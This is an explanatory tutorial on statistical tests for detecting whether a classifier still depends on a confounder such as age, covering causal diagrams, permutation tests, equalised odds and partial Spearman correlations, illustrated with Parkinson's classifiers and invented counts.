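# Testing whether a trained classifier still relies on a confounding variable

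## The problem and the statistics it needs

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into groups, such as patients and healthy people. If the examples come from volunteers or ordinary records rather than an experiment, the groups tend to differ in more than the label. The patients may be older, or a different hospital may have made their scans. A classifier can then reach good accuracy by detecting age or hospital instead of disease, and these variables are called confounders. After training, researchers can use several statistical tests to check whether a classifier's output still depends on a confounder in a way that the disease does not explain.

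One example is a classifier that has to detect Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, from a phone's accelerometer data. The example is based on mPower, an iPhone study that Bot described in *The mPower study, Parkinson disease mobile data collected using ResearchKit* (2016). Participants walked 20 steps in a straight line, turned round and stood still for 30 seconds while the phone recorded their motion. Patients averaged about 61 years old and controls about 35, as Sieberts, Schaff and colleagues reported in *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson’s disease severity* (2021). Age slows walking whether or not a person is ill, so slow steps are a sign of both age and Parkinson's. Age gaps also occur outside phone studies. In *Similarity Gait Networks with XAI for Parkinson’s Disease Classification*, the 51 patients were older than the 53 healthy controls by about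 1.36 standard deviations.

The notation is the same throughout:

- **Y**, the outcome, is the label the classifier learns to predict: 1 for a patient, 0 for a control.
- **A**, the confounder, is a measured nuisance variable associated with both the outcome and the features. Here it is age. Some papers write it C.
- **X** stands for the features, the numbers that describe a person's walk. In a neural network X can also mean the internal values that the network computes from its input.
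- **R**, the prediction score, is the classifier's output for a test case, usually the predicted probability that Y = 1.

Age is not an input to this classifier. Whatever R reflects of age, it reflects through X.

### Where the link between age and disease comes from

Researchers draw their assumptions about such a situation as a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, draw three arrows for the phone study. The disease changes how people walk (Y → X), age also changes how they walk (A → X), and age is a risk factor for the disease (A → Y).

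A path is any unbroken run of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. An open path carries statistical association, unlike a blocked one. Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed, and *Biased Exposure–Health Effect Estimates from Selection in Cohort Studies* lists three ways to do that: restricting the data to one value, splitting the data by value, or adjusting for the variable in a regression. A path through the middle variable of a chain (A → X → R) or through a common cause (X ← A → Y) is open, and conditioning on that variable blocks it. A path through a common effect of two variables, called a collider, is blocked until someone conditions on the collider.

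Colliders matter here because conditioning on one can create another association between age and disease. Let S record whether a person enrolled. Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out that younger people are more at ease with technology and so more likely to join a phone study, while patients have more reason to join than healthy people do. S is therefore a collider, A → S ← Y. The data contain only people who enrolled, so every analysis conditions on S, which opens the path between A and Y. An older person who enrolled despite the technology probably had a particular reason to, and having the disease is a likely one. Age and disease would therefore be associated in the sample even if age had no effect on disease.

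Definitions of a confound differ on whether it matters why the variable is linked to the outcome. In *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017) call a variable a confound only if its association with the outcome in the sample is unrepresentative of the population where the classifier will be used. Under this definition, the enrolment effect counts as confounding, but a risk that older people everywhere share does not. The definition of A given above includes both. The data alone cannot distinguish the two effects, so the choice of definition depends on what the classifier is for.

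### Why good test accuracy proves little

The usual check on a classifier is to split the data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other, but any bias in the sample will be present in both parts. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) gives an extreme example. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but most of the patients in the sample are men and most of the controls are women, and the features reveal sex but nothing about disease. The classifier will be very accurate on every split but fail in the general population.

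In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) trained a large neural network to detect Parkinson's from the speech of 253 people. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.843, lower than the 0.875 obtained from age alone.

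That comparison shows that age *could* account for the network's performance, but not that the network used age. Among people between 60 and 80, the network scored 0.787 and age alone scored 0.568, so the recordings do seem to contain some sign of disease beyond age. Recruitment site was another confounder, since every Canadian participant in the Parkinson's data was a patient. Among US participants in the same age band, the network's AUC was 0.726. None of this could be seen from the original AUC of 0.843. None of the 13 published voice studies of Parkinson's that Shukla and colleagues reviewed had reported a baseline built from demographic data alone.

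### Correlation with age, and conditional independence

A correlation between R and A that is clearly above zero does not show that the classifier is confounded. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, explains that if the outcome is associated with the confounder, even a model that does not use the confounder will produce scores associated with it, because the scores correlate with the outcome.

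The invented counts below illustrate this for 600 test cases. For simplicity, each person is "older" or "younger" and each score is "high" or "low". The age-blind classifier responds only to signs of disease, and the age-only classifier responds only to signs of age.

| Group | People | High scores, age-blind classifier | High scores, age-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 240 | 168 (70%) | 200 (83%) |
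| Younger patients | 60 | 42 (70%) | 10 (17%) |
| Older controls | 60 | 18 (30%) | 50 (83%) |
| Younger controls | 240 | 72 (30%) | 40 (17%) |

Both classifiers give a high score to 210 of the 300 patients and 90 of the 300 controls, so both are 70% accurate. Both classifiers' scores also correlate with age. The age-blind classifier gives a high score to 62% of older people and 38% of younger people, while the age-only classifier gives one to 83% of older people and 17% of younger people.

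Two variables R and A are independent, written R ⊥ A, if P(R, A) = P(R)P(A), which means that knowing one gives no information about the other. The age-blind classifier's scores are not independent of age. Half the scores are high and half the people are older, so if score and age were independent, 25% of people would be older and have high scores. The actual figure is 31%.

Conditional independence, R ⊥ A | Y, requires the same equation to hold among people with the same outcome: P(R, A | Y) = P(R | Y)P(A | Y). Among the patients, the age-blind classifier gives 70% a high score, and 80% are older. The product is 56%, which matches the 168 of 300 patients who are both older and high-scoring. The same is true of the controls (30% × 20% = 6%, or 18 of 300), so R ⊥ A | Y holds. It fails for the age-only classifier, where 67% of patients are both older and high-scoring instead of 56%. That classifier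 satisfies a different condition, R ⊥ Y | A. Within each age group, it gives patients and controls high scores equally often, so once age is fixed, its scores carry no information about disease. A real classifier may well pick up some of each signal, and then neither condition holds.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues put the same point into algebra for the case of linear effects and standardised variables. Let θ be the direct effect of age on a feature, β the effect of disease on that feature, and γ the effect of age on disease. Then

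Cov(X, A) = θ + βγ.

A feature that age does not affect directly (θ = 0) still covaries with age by βγ. In the table, the age-blind score correlates at 0.4 with disease, disease correlates at 0.6 with age, and the score's correlation with age is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The mistake carries over to tests on a network's internal features. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer network on images that never contained a particular artificial mark, an inserted microscope lens. They then audited the same network on sets of images in which the mark's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. They used a linear probe, a simple model that tries to predict the mark from the network's internal values. As the correlation rose, the probe assigned the mark more importance, up to 12% of the total across all the concepts in the audit. Their own method, which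 accounts for the outcome and the other concepts, kept the mark's share below 1% in the last two layers.

### What conditioning on the outcome blocks

In the diagram, age affects the score by a direct route, A → X → R, and by routes through disease, such as A → Y → X → R. Conditioning on Y blocks the routes through disease. If R and A remain associated, the direct route is the likely explanation, so Spisak describes a test of R ⊥ A | Y as a check on whether that route is blocked. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) likewise describes adjustment as successful when the only open path left from the confounder to the score runs through Y.

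However, R and A can be associated among people with the same diagnosis even if age has no direct effect on the features. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also draw a fuller diagram with an unmeasured variable U that affects both disease and walking. If age causes disease, Y is a collider on the path A → Y ← U → X → R, and by the collider rule, conditioning on Y opens that path.

Adjustment is any step meant to stop the classifier using the confounder, and three methods are common in this literature. Matching selects a subset of the data in which patients and controls have the same distribution of A, and discards the rest. Inverse probability weighting keeps every case but weights the training cases, using weights estimated from the data, so that A and Y are no longer associated in the weighted sample. Residualisation regresses each feature on A and trains the classifier on the residuals. Matching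 and weighting therefore target the association between A and Y, while residualisation targets the association between A and X. All three can fail. For example, the model used to estimate the weights may be wrong, and a linear regression leaves nonlinear effects of age in the features. Much of the demand for tests comes from people who have adjusted and want to know whether it worked.

### P-values, power and the permutation test

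The counts in the table were chosen to satisfy R ⊥ A | Y exactly. Real counts almost never will, even for a classifier that ignores age, so we need to test whether the departure from conditional independence is larger than chance would produce.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that some association is zero, and a statistic that grows as the data depart from that hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. If an analyst rejects the null hypothesis whenever p ≤ 0.05, the false-positive rate is 5%, meaning that over many uses the test rejects about one in twenty true null hypotheses. Power is how often the test rejects a false null hypothesis, and it rises with sample size and the strength of the association.

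A large p-value is not evidence that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that it means the data are unsurprising under the null, and that the same data would be unsurprising under many other hypotheses too. Misreading a large p-value is a frequent risk in confounder tests, because analysts often hope to find no association. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical education.

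A permutation test obtains the p-value by shuffling. To test R ⊥ A in the example:

1. Compute the statistic on the real data, say the size of the gap between older and younger people in their share of high scores.
2. Shuffle the ages among the test cases, leaving the scores where they are, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.
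4. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but the cases must be independent, so ten recordings from one person can't be shuffled as if they came from ten people.

Adding the ones in the formula keeps the test from rejecting a true null hypothesis too often. If the null hypothesis is true, the real statistic comes from the same distribution as the shuffled ones and is equally likely to take any rank among them. With m shuffles there are m + 1 ranks, so the chance that b or fewer shuffles reach the real value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010) derive this in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* and show the effect of using b/m instead. With 20 shuffles and a 5% cut-off, b/m rejects a true null hypothesis 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 shuffles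 the rate is 5.1%, which hardly matters for one test but matters a good deal for thousands. Someone who runs 30,000 tests with 1,000 shuffles each should expect about 30 p-values of exactly zero when there is nothing to find, and no correction for multiple testing will remove them. Spisak's published formula uses b/m, so anyone who codes that test from the paper should add the ones. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives an easy way to remember the rule, which is to count the unshuffled data as one of the shuffles.

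For the age-blind classifier, the four steps give a gap of 24 percentage points, while the gaps in the shuffled data scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 4 points. With 999 shuffles, almost certainly none would come near 24, and p would be 0.001. (With 60 people instead of 600, the standard deviation would be about 13 points, and the test would miss a true gap of 24 at least half the time.) The test correctly rejects R ⊥ A for this classifier. But shuffling the ages freely breaks their link with disease as well as their link with the scores, and the link with disease produced the gap. A test of R ⊥ A | Y has to shuffle in a way that preserves the link between age and disease.

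## Choosing which independence to test

Before choosing how to shuffle, an analyst has to choose a null hypothesis. R ⊥ A | Y is one candidate, and it is not always the right one. Chaibub Neto and colleagues examine five relations among the test cases:

- R with Y: do patients and controls get different scores?
- R with A: do scores differ with age?
- A with Y: do patients and controls in this sample differ in age?
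- R with Y given A: among people of the same age, do patients and controls get different scores?
- R with A given Y: among people with the same diagnosis, do scores differ with age?

The null hypothesis is independence each time, but whether a rejection is good news depends on the test. Spisak's "partial confounder test" has the null hypothesis R ⊥ A | Y, which describes an unconfounded classifier, so a rejection is bad news. The "full confounder test" has the null hypothesis R ⊥ Y | A, which describes a classifier whose scores reflect only the confounder. Rejecting it is only modestly good news, because a classifier that relies mostly on age and slightly on disease will also lead to a rejection.

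### What each causal diagram implies

Without the features, the diagram can contain three links among A, Y and R. Age and disease can each affect the score through the person's walk (A → R and Y → R), and they can be associated with each other through causation, enrolment or both (A — Y).

Without adjustment, all three links are present. Every pair of variables is then directly linked, and conditioning on the third variable cannot block a direct link, so none of the five independences holds.

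A classifier that detects only age lacks the link Y → R. Its scores still differ between patients and controls because patients are older, but the difference disappears when age is held fixed, so R ⊥ Y | A holds. If an adjustment has instead removed age's direct effect from the features, the link A → R is missing. Age and score are then associated only through disease, so R ⊥ A | Y holds.

Matching and weighting remove the link between A and Y. The only path left between them is A → R ← Y, where R is a collider and blocks it, so A ⊥ Y. Both arrows into R are still there. (After weighting, A ⊥ Y holds only in the weighted sample, so the tests have to use the weights too.)

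| Relation | No adjustment | Score reflects only the confounder | Features cleaned | Data balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R with Y | dependent | dependent | dependent | dependent |
| R with A | dependent | dependent | dependent | dependent |
| A with Y | dependent | dependent | dependent | **independent** |
| R with Y given A | dependent | **independent** | dependent | dependent |
| R with A given Y | dependent | dependent | **independent** | dependent |

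For linear effects the same table follows from the algebra of the previous section, where θ is the direct effect of age on a feature, β the effect of disease on it and γ the effect of age on disease. The partial covariance Cov(X, A | Y) is the covariance that remains after removing the linear effect of Y. For standardised variables it is

Cov(X, A | Y) = Cov(X, A) − Cov(X, Y) Cov(A, Y) = (θ + βγ) − (β + θγ)γ = θ(1 − γ²).

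By the same steps, Cov(X, Y | A) = β(1 − γ²). So the feature's partial covariance with age or disease is zero only if that variable has no direct effect on the feature. The plain covariances, θ + βγ with age and β + θγ with disease, each depend on both effects.

### Faithfulness, and how residualisation breaks it

A causal diagram guarantees the independences in the table but not the dependences. The dependences require a further assumption, called faithfulness, that the data contain no independences except those the diagram implies. Faithfulness can fail when two effects cancel. For example, if β = 0.4, γ = 0.6 and θ = −0.24, then θ + βγ = 0, and the feature is uncorrelated with age even though age affects it directly.

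Such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence in nature, but linear residualisation produces one by design. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) showed that residualised features do not have the "features cleaned" pattern, although Chaibub Neto and colleagues had earlier expected them to. Regressing a feature on age alone gives a slope of θ + βγ, which includes the part of the association that runs through disease. Subtracting all of it makes the feature uncorrelated with age overall, but leaves a partial covariance of −βγ(1 − γ²) once disease is held fixed, which is −0.15 when β = 0.4 and γ = 0.6. This covariance does not depend on θ, so residualising a feature that age never affected makes it dependent on age given the diagnosis, which it was not before.

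If someone residualises the features and then rejects R ⊥ A | Y, the rejection may therefore be a product of the adjustment. Chaibub Neto concludes that it makes no sense to apply the pattern check to residualised data. The paper's alternative is to regress each feature on age and disease together and subtract only the age term. This removes θ and leaves β, so the "features cleaned" column applies. In 1,000 simulated datasets where the linear model was correct, the partial correlations of prediction and confounder given the outcome stayed close to zero after this adjustment. When the true effects were quadratic, they spread widely, and the test detected the failure. Replacing the straight lines with flexible curves brought them back towards zero.

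Sample size also matters when reading patterns. Each adjusted column contains one independence, and the evidence for it is a test that fails to reject, which can happen just because the sample is small. Rejecting independence for the other four relations gives some protection, because a sample too small to detect anything would fail to reject those too. This does not help if the association being tested is much weaker than the other four.

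### When the data are balanced

The "data balanced" column is the easiest to misread. Matching patients and controls on age does not remove the dependence between R and A given Y, so if a retrained classifier gets a tiny p-value in a test of R ⊥ A | Y, that does not mean the matching failed. Matching changes who is in the sample, but the older people in it still walk more slowly than younger people with the same diagnosis. In the formula, setting γ to zero turns θ(1 − γ²) into θ, so the partial covariance grows for the same direct effect. Features that reflect only age become less useful to the retrained classifier, but it will still use a feature that reflects both age and disease.

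Testing A ⊥ Y checks whether matching worked. After matching in the phone study, Chaibub Neto and colleagues rejected every independence except A ⊥ Y, and counted the result as a success.

Spisak would consider the same result a failure, because an open path A → X → R is confounding bias on Spisak's account. Spisak adds that when this bias occurs, the confounder typically affects the outcome but doesn't have to.

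A hypothetical classifier illustrates the difference between the two readings. It responds to both age and disease, giving a high score to 85% of older patients, 55% of younger patients, 45% of older controls and 15% of younger controls. The table compares its accuracy with that of the age-blind classifier from the previous section in three samples of 600 people that differ only in who has the disease.

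| Sample | Classifier that responds to both | Age-blind classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of patients older, 20% of controls older | 79% | 70% |
| Half of each group older | 70% | 70% |
| 20% of patients older, 80% of controls older | 61% | 70% |

In the balanced sample, responding to age does not improve this classifier's accuracy. It detects more of the older patients but raises the false alarm rate among older controls by the same amount, and accuracy is 70% within each age group. Chaibub Neto and colleagues set out to detect confounding in a classifier's *predictive performance*, and by that standard the 70% is unconfounded. Yet in all three samples, the scores differ by 30 percentage points between older and younger people with the same diagnosis. Spisak's test would have revealed the resulting risk that, in a clinic where age and disease are associated, accuracy will rise if patients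 tend to be older than controls and fall if they tend to be younger.

*Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, also by Chaibub Neto, supports the second concern. A classifier's accuracy on new cases depends on their features, so if the confounder affects those features, accuracy still depends on the confounder, even if the training data were perfectly balanced. Balancing the training data made the classifier more stable, and also adjusting the test features for the confounder made it more stable still.

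The two readings answer different questions, so a researcher with matched data can report both. If the test of A ⊥ Y does not reject independence and the ages in each group are also similar, age is probably not inflating the measured accuracy. If the test of R ⊥ A | Y rejects independence, the score still varies with age among people with the same diagnosis. The researcher cannot infer from the "data balanced" pattern that the classifier did not learn to use age. A ⊥ Y describes the sample, not the classifier, so matching only the test cases would give the same pattern for a classifier trained on unmatched data.

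### The same condition in fairness research

Researchers studying algorithmic discrimination arrived at R ⊥ A | Y separately. Their A is a protected attribute such as race, and their Y might be whether a person repays a loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named the condition equalised odds. For a yes-or-no prediction, it means that the chance of approval is the same across groups among people who will repay, and also among people who will default.

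They proposed equalized odds as a replacement for demographic parity, which requires R ⊥ A. They objected that parity rules out even a perfect predictor if the outcome is associated with the attribute, which is also the previous section's objection to testing R ⊥ A. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines when the two conditions can hold together. In a group where a share p has the disease, the age-blind classifier gives a high score to 30% + 40% × p of the people. Under equalized odds, older and younger people can get high scores equally often only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the classifier gives patients and controls high scores at the same rate.

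If a score satisfies equalised odds, so does every yes-or-no decision made by applying a single cut-off to it, as Hardt and colleagues note. But decisions at one cut-off can satisfy equalised odds even when the scores behind them differ with age, so it is better to test R itself than a thresholded version of it. Summary measures can also hide a violation. *FairBalance* (2021) describes the average odds difference, which averages the gap between groups among positive cases and the gap among negative cases, as a relaxed version of equalised odds. These two gaps can cancel if scores are higher for older people among patients and for younger people among controls.

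In *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (2020), Romano, Bates and Candès introduced what they describe as the first formal test of equalised odds. The test applies to any fixed prediction rule and uses test cases to compare the real attribute with artificial copies drawn from the attribute's distribution given Y.

One of their simulations bears directly on the dispute over balanced data. The outcome is numeric and has the same distribution in both groups, so A ⊥ Y holds exactly. But 90% of the cases come from one group, and a different feature predicts the outcome in each group. An ordinary linear regression mainly learned the majority's rule. Its typical error was 1.79 for the majority and 4.96 for the minority, and the test rejected equalised odds (p = 0.001), a problem that checking only A ⊥ Y would have missed.

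Romano and colleagues then trained a second model with a penalty for violating equalised odds. The minority's error fell to 3.07, the majority's rose to 3.35, and the overall error rose from 2.29 to 3.33. The test's p-value was now 0.452. Enforcing R ⊥ A | Y can therefore reduce accuracy substantially, which is a reason not to require it when the only concern is whether a reported accuracy is inflated.

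Tests that use only Y, A and R also cannot always show how a score depends on A. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations in which these variables have exactly the same joint distribution, and R ⊥ A | Y fails in both. In one, the score adds the protected attribute to a feature that reflects the outcome. In the other, the score is a single feature, such as income, which the attribute affects and which itself determines the chance of repayment. Most people would object more to the first score.

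The causal diagram for the Parkinson's classifier excludes the income-like case because the disease changes how people walk, not the other way round. The pattern table depends on that direction, so it does not apply to a classifier that predicts an outcome from its causes, such as a future illness from present habits.

### Whether age adds anything to the score

Another possible conditional independence among the three variables is Y ⊥ A | R, which holds if older and younger people with the same score are equally likely to have the disease. The test would check whether age adds any information about disease beyond the score.

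Testing Y against A given R does not help to tell the four situations apart, because the two are dependent in all four. Without balancing, Y and A have a direct link that conditioning on R cannot block. With balancing, R is a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path between them. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* includes this dependence in its list of expected relations.

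Finding that Y ⊥ A | R holds is not evidence that the classifier ignores A. Hardt and colleagues call this property "matching frequencies" and show that the most accurate possible score has it when the score is free to use the protected attribute. They regard it as a sign that the score makes full use of the attribute. In the linear model, the property requires γ = (θ + βγ)(β + θγ), for example γ = 0.6 with θ and β both about 0.48. This is another violation of faithfulness, because it requires another exact balance of effects, but in this case training for accuracy pushes the classifier towards that balance.

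Spisak sets Y ⊥ A | R aside for two reasons. First, whether a model captures all the variance in the confounder is of little interest when the aim is to diagnose bias. Second, a test of Y ⊥ A | R would have to model the confounder given the score. It would then lose an advantage of Spisak's tests, which need a model of how the confounder and the outcome are related but require no assumption about the often irregular distribution of the scores.

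### Testing predictions or features

All of these relations can also be tested with the features X in place of R. The results can differ because the features can contain information about age that the classifier does not use. Suppose a network computes 16 internal values from each recording, and one of them tracks age closely. If the final layer gives that value a weight of zero, the features depend on age given the diagnosis, but the score may not.

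R is a function of X, so if all the features are *jointly* independent of A given Y, then R is too. The independence must be joint because two features can each be independent of age while their combination reveals it. If the features do depend on A given Y, however, R may or may not. The classifier may even use an age-related feature to remove age from its score. For example, if one feature is the sum of a disease signal and age, and another is age alone, a classifier that subtracts the second from the first produces a score free of age. A test on the features would reject independence, while a test on the scores would correctly find no dependence.

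*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which concerns systems that detect faked inputs, includes this distinction in its definition of a shortcut. A confounder is a shortcut only if it is associated with the label in the training data and the model exploits the whole path from the confounder through the input and the internal representation to the prediction. Finding the confounder in the representation establishes only part of that path. According to the framework, diagnosing the whole path requires an experiment that changes the confounder while preserving the real signal.

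For a finished classifier, then, it is natural to test the predictions. *DISCO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to want them independent of the nuisance variables given Y. It proves that, under its assumed causal diagram, such predictions carry no spurious effect and no indirect effect through those variables.

Testing the features makes sense when others will reuse them. If a hospital publishes a network's internal values, for example, a later classifier could use the age information that the original one ignored. Testing the features is also useful right after cleaning them, before anyone spends time on training, and to find which features are responsible when a test on the scores has rejected independence. However, an analyst who tests 50 features separately at the 5% level should expect two or three rejections even if none of the features depends on age, and so has to correct for the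 number of tests.

### From the question to the null hypothesis

| Question | Null hypothesis | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| Did matching or weighting remove the link between age and disease? | A ⊥ Y, in the matched or weighted test cases | The link is still there |
| Do the scores contain any information about disease beyond age? | R ⊥ Y \| A | Yes, though possibly very little |
| Does the score vary with age among people with the same diagnosis? | R ⊥ A \| Y | Yes, which is to be expected after matching, weighting or linear residualisation |
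| Did removing age's direct effect from the features work? | R ⊥ A \| Y | Some of the effect remains, if the assumed diagram is right |
| Could another classifier recover age from these features, beyond what the diagnosis reveals? | X ⊥ A \| Y, for all features jointly | Yes, whether or not the present classifier does so |
| Would knowing a person's age improve on the score? | Y ⊥ A \| R | Yes, but this is not a test for confounding |

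## Partial rank correlations and other tests on residuals

One way to hold the outcome fixed is to subtract its effect. The analyst uses the outcome (here, a diagnosis) to predict each person's score and, separately, their age, then checks whether the two prediction errors, called residuals, are correlated. If people who are older than predicted also tend to score higher than predicted, the score varies with age in a way that the diagnosis does not explain. All the tests in this section follow this plan, but they differ in how they make the predictions and compare the residuals. Poor predictions cause most of their false positives.

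### The partial Spearman correlation

The Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on ranks. The lowest score gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied values share the average of their ranks. Ranks suit prediction scores because many classifiers squeeze their output towards 0 and 1, which does not change the ranks as long as the scores stay in the same order.

The partial Spearman correlation of R and A given Y is the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of Y's ranks from the ranks of both. An analyst can fit the two straight lines and correlate the residuals, or get the same number from three plain Spearman correlations:

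ρ(R, A | Y) = [ρ(R, A) − ρ(R, Y) ρ(A, Y)] / √([1 − ρ(R, Y)²] [1 − ρ(A, Y)²]).

The product in the numerator is the correlation R and A would have if they were related only through Y and all the relations between ranks were linear. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose 400 test cases give ρ(R, A) = 0.45, ρ(R, Y) = 0.60 and ρ(A, Y) = 0.50. Then

ρ(R, A | Y) = (0.45 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.693 = 0.217.

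The usual test computes t = ρ √((n − 3) / (1 − ρ²)), where ρ is the partial correlation, and compares t with a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. Here t is about 4.4 and p about 0.00001, so the test rejects R ⊥ A | Y. If ρ(R, A) had been 0.30, the product of 0.60 and 0.50, the partial correlation would have been 0.

The same three numbers also give the test of R ⊥ Y | A. Swapping the roles of A and Y,

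ρ(R, Y | A) = (0.60 − 0.45 × 0.50) / √(0.7975 × 0.75) = 0.375 / 0.773 = 0.485,

with t about 11. Taken at face value, the two results mean that the score contains information about disease beyond age and about age beyond disease. For the age-blind and age-only classifiers in the first section's table, ρ(R, A | Y) is 0 and 0.58.

### What a straight line leaves behind

The formula removes only a *linear* effect of ranks. Suppose Y is a graded measure of symptom severity, and both scores and ages rise with severity at first and then level off. A straight line fitted to either curve runs too low in the middle and too high at both ends. The residuals for both score and age will then tend to be positive for people with middling symptoms and negative for people at either end. The two sets of residuals are therefore correlated even if score and age are unrelated among people with the same severity.

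To put this in symbols, let d_R(y) be the gap between the true average rank of R at Y = y and the fitted line, and define d_A(y) in the same way for A. If R ⊥ A | Y holds, the covariance of the residuals is

average of d_R(Y) × d_A(Y).

It is zero if either relation is straight. If both bend, it usually isn't zero, and collecting more data does not shrink it.

The preprint *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021) measured the effect by simulation, and the rates below come from it. The outcome was drawn from a normal distribution. The confounder and the score were each a multiple of the outcome plus separate noise, so the score was linked to the confounder only through the outcome. Each multiplier took the values 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, which gives 16 combinations. For each combination, Spisak generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases and counted how often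 p fell below 0.05. With 1,000 repetitions, an observed rate of up to 0.065 is compatible with a true rate of 0.05.

| Noise | Relation to the outcome | False-positive rate of partial Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Straight line | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Slightly non-normal | Straight line | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| Normal | S-shaped | 0.04 to 0.18 |

The rate of 0.18 occurred when both multipliers were 3. Ranking did help in the S-shaped case, where the linear form of the conditional permutation test, which fits a straight line to the raw values, rejected up to 99% of the time.

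The error rate of 0.18 is for a sample of 1,000. It would be higher in a larger sample, because the bias stays the same while the test becomes more sensitive to it. There is a small bias even in the first row of the table, because ranking makes a linear relation between normal variables slightly nonlinear. For two normal variables with Pearson correlation r, the Spearman correlation is (6/π) arcsin(r/2). Suppose R and A each have a Pearson correlation of 0.707 with Y and are related only through Y, so their correlation with each other is 0.707² = 0.5. The Spearman correlations are then 0.690 with Y and 0.483 with each other. The partial Spearman correlation would be zero if R and A had a Spearman correlation of 0.690² = 0.476, but it is 0.012. This hardly matters with 1,000 cases, but with 10,000 the test would reject more than 20% of the time. Pearson's partial correlation is exactly zero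 in this example.

According to Spisak, nonlinear and non-normal relations are common in classifier output, partly because modellers use regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, to prevent overfitting. In one analysis of brain scans, the Pearson and Spearman partial correlations both detected a dependence, but Spisak's own test did not. Spisak thinks both results were probably false positives, although no one can be certain with real data.

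### When the outcome is a diagnosis

Spisak's simulated outcomes in that comparison were continuous. The curvature problem disappears when the outcome has only two values, as a diagnosis does, because the fitted line passes exactly through each group's mean. Subtracting the line leaves each person's difference from the mean of their own group. If R ⊥ A | Y holds, these differences in R and A have zero covariance, whatever the shape of the distributions.

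Subtracting group means therefore removes the source of correlations like the one in *Rank correlation under categorical confounding*. In its simulation, height and salary are independent within each sex, but their plain Spearman correlation across 150 men and 150 women is 0.137.

The p-value can still be wrong if the groups differ in spread. Suppose the test uses Pearson correlation, the two groups are equally large, and both R and A have a standard deviation of 1 among controls and 3 among patients. The estimated covariance is the average, across people, of the score residual times the age residual. If R ⊥ A | Y holds, the variance of this product is 1 × 1 = 1 among controls and 9 × 9 = 81 among patients, or 41 on average. The t formula instead multiplies the average variance of R by the average variance of A, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. The standard deviation of the correlation is therefore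 √(41/25) = 1.28 times what the t formula implies, so a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis about 12.6% of the time, and a larger sample does not fix this.

How much this matters depends on the pattern of the spreads:

- If only one in ten people belongs to the group with the larger spread, the rate rises to 24%.
- If R varies more among patients and A varies more among controls, by the same factor of 3, the rate falls to about 0.1%, and the test loses power.
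- If only one of the two variables differs in spread, the rate stays at 5%.
- With ranks in place of raw values, the original example gives about 8% when the groups have the same means, because ranks compress extreme values.

An analyst with a binary outcome can avoid the problem by running an ordinary Spearman test among the patients and another among the controls, and rejecting R ⊥ A | Y if either p-value is at most 0.025. Shah and Peters (2018) point out in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that when the conditioning variable has two values, the problem reduces to testing independence twice. Shuffling ages within each diagnosis, which the next section describes, works on the same principle.

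### Conditioning on age

The other test, of R ⊥ Y | A, holds age fixed. Because age has many values, the curvature problem returns even though the outcome is a diagnosis. The invented data below describe another classifier that responds only to age. Both the disease and high scores are rare until old age.

| Age group | Patients | Controls | Patients with high scores | Controls with high scores |
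|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest 200 | 10 | 190 | 1 (10%) | 19 (10%) |
| Middle 200 | 10 | 190 | 1 (10%) | 19 (10%) |
| Oldest 200 | 130 | 70 | 91 (70%) | 49 (70%) |

Within each age group, patients and controls get high scores equally often, so R ⊥ Y | A holds exactly. But the partial Spearman correlation of R and Y given A is 0.145, with t about 3.6 and p about 0.0004. A researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the scores contain information about disease beyond age.

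The number comes from the gaps between the actual shares and those predicted by a straight line. The shares of patients in the three groups are 5%, 5% and 65%, and the best-fitting line predicts −5%, 25% and 55%, which leaves gaps of +10, −20 and +10 percentage points. The shares of high scores are 10%, 10% and 70%, and the line predicts 0%, 30% and 60%, which leaves the same gaps. Because the two gaps in each group have the same sign, their products are all positive and add up.

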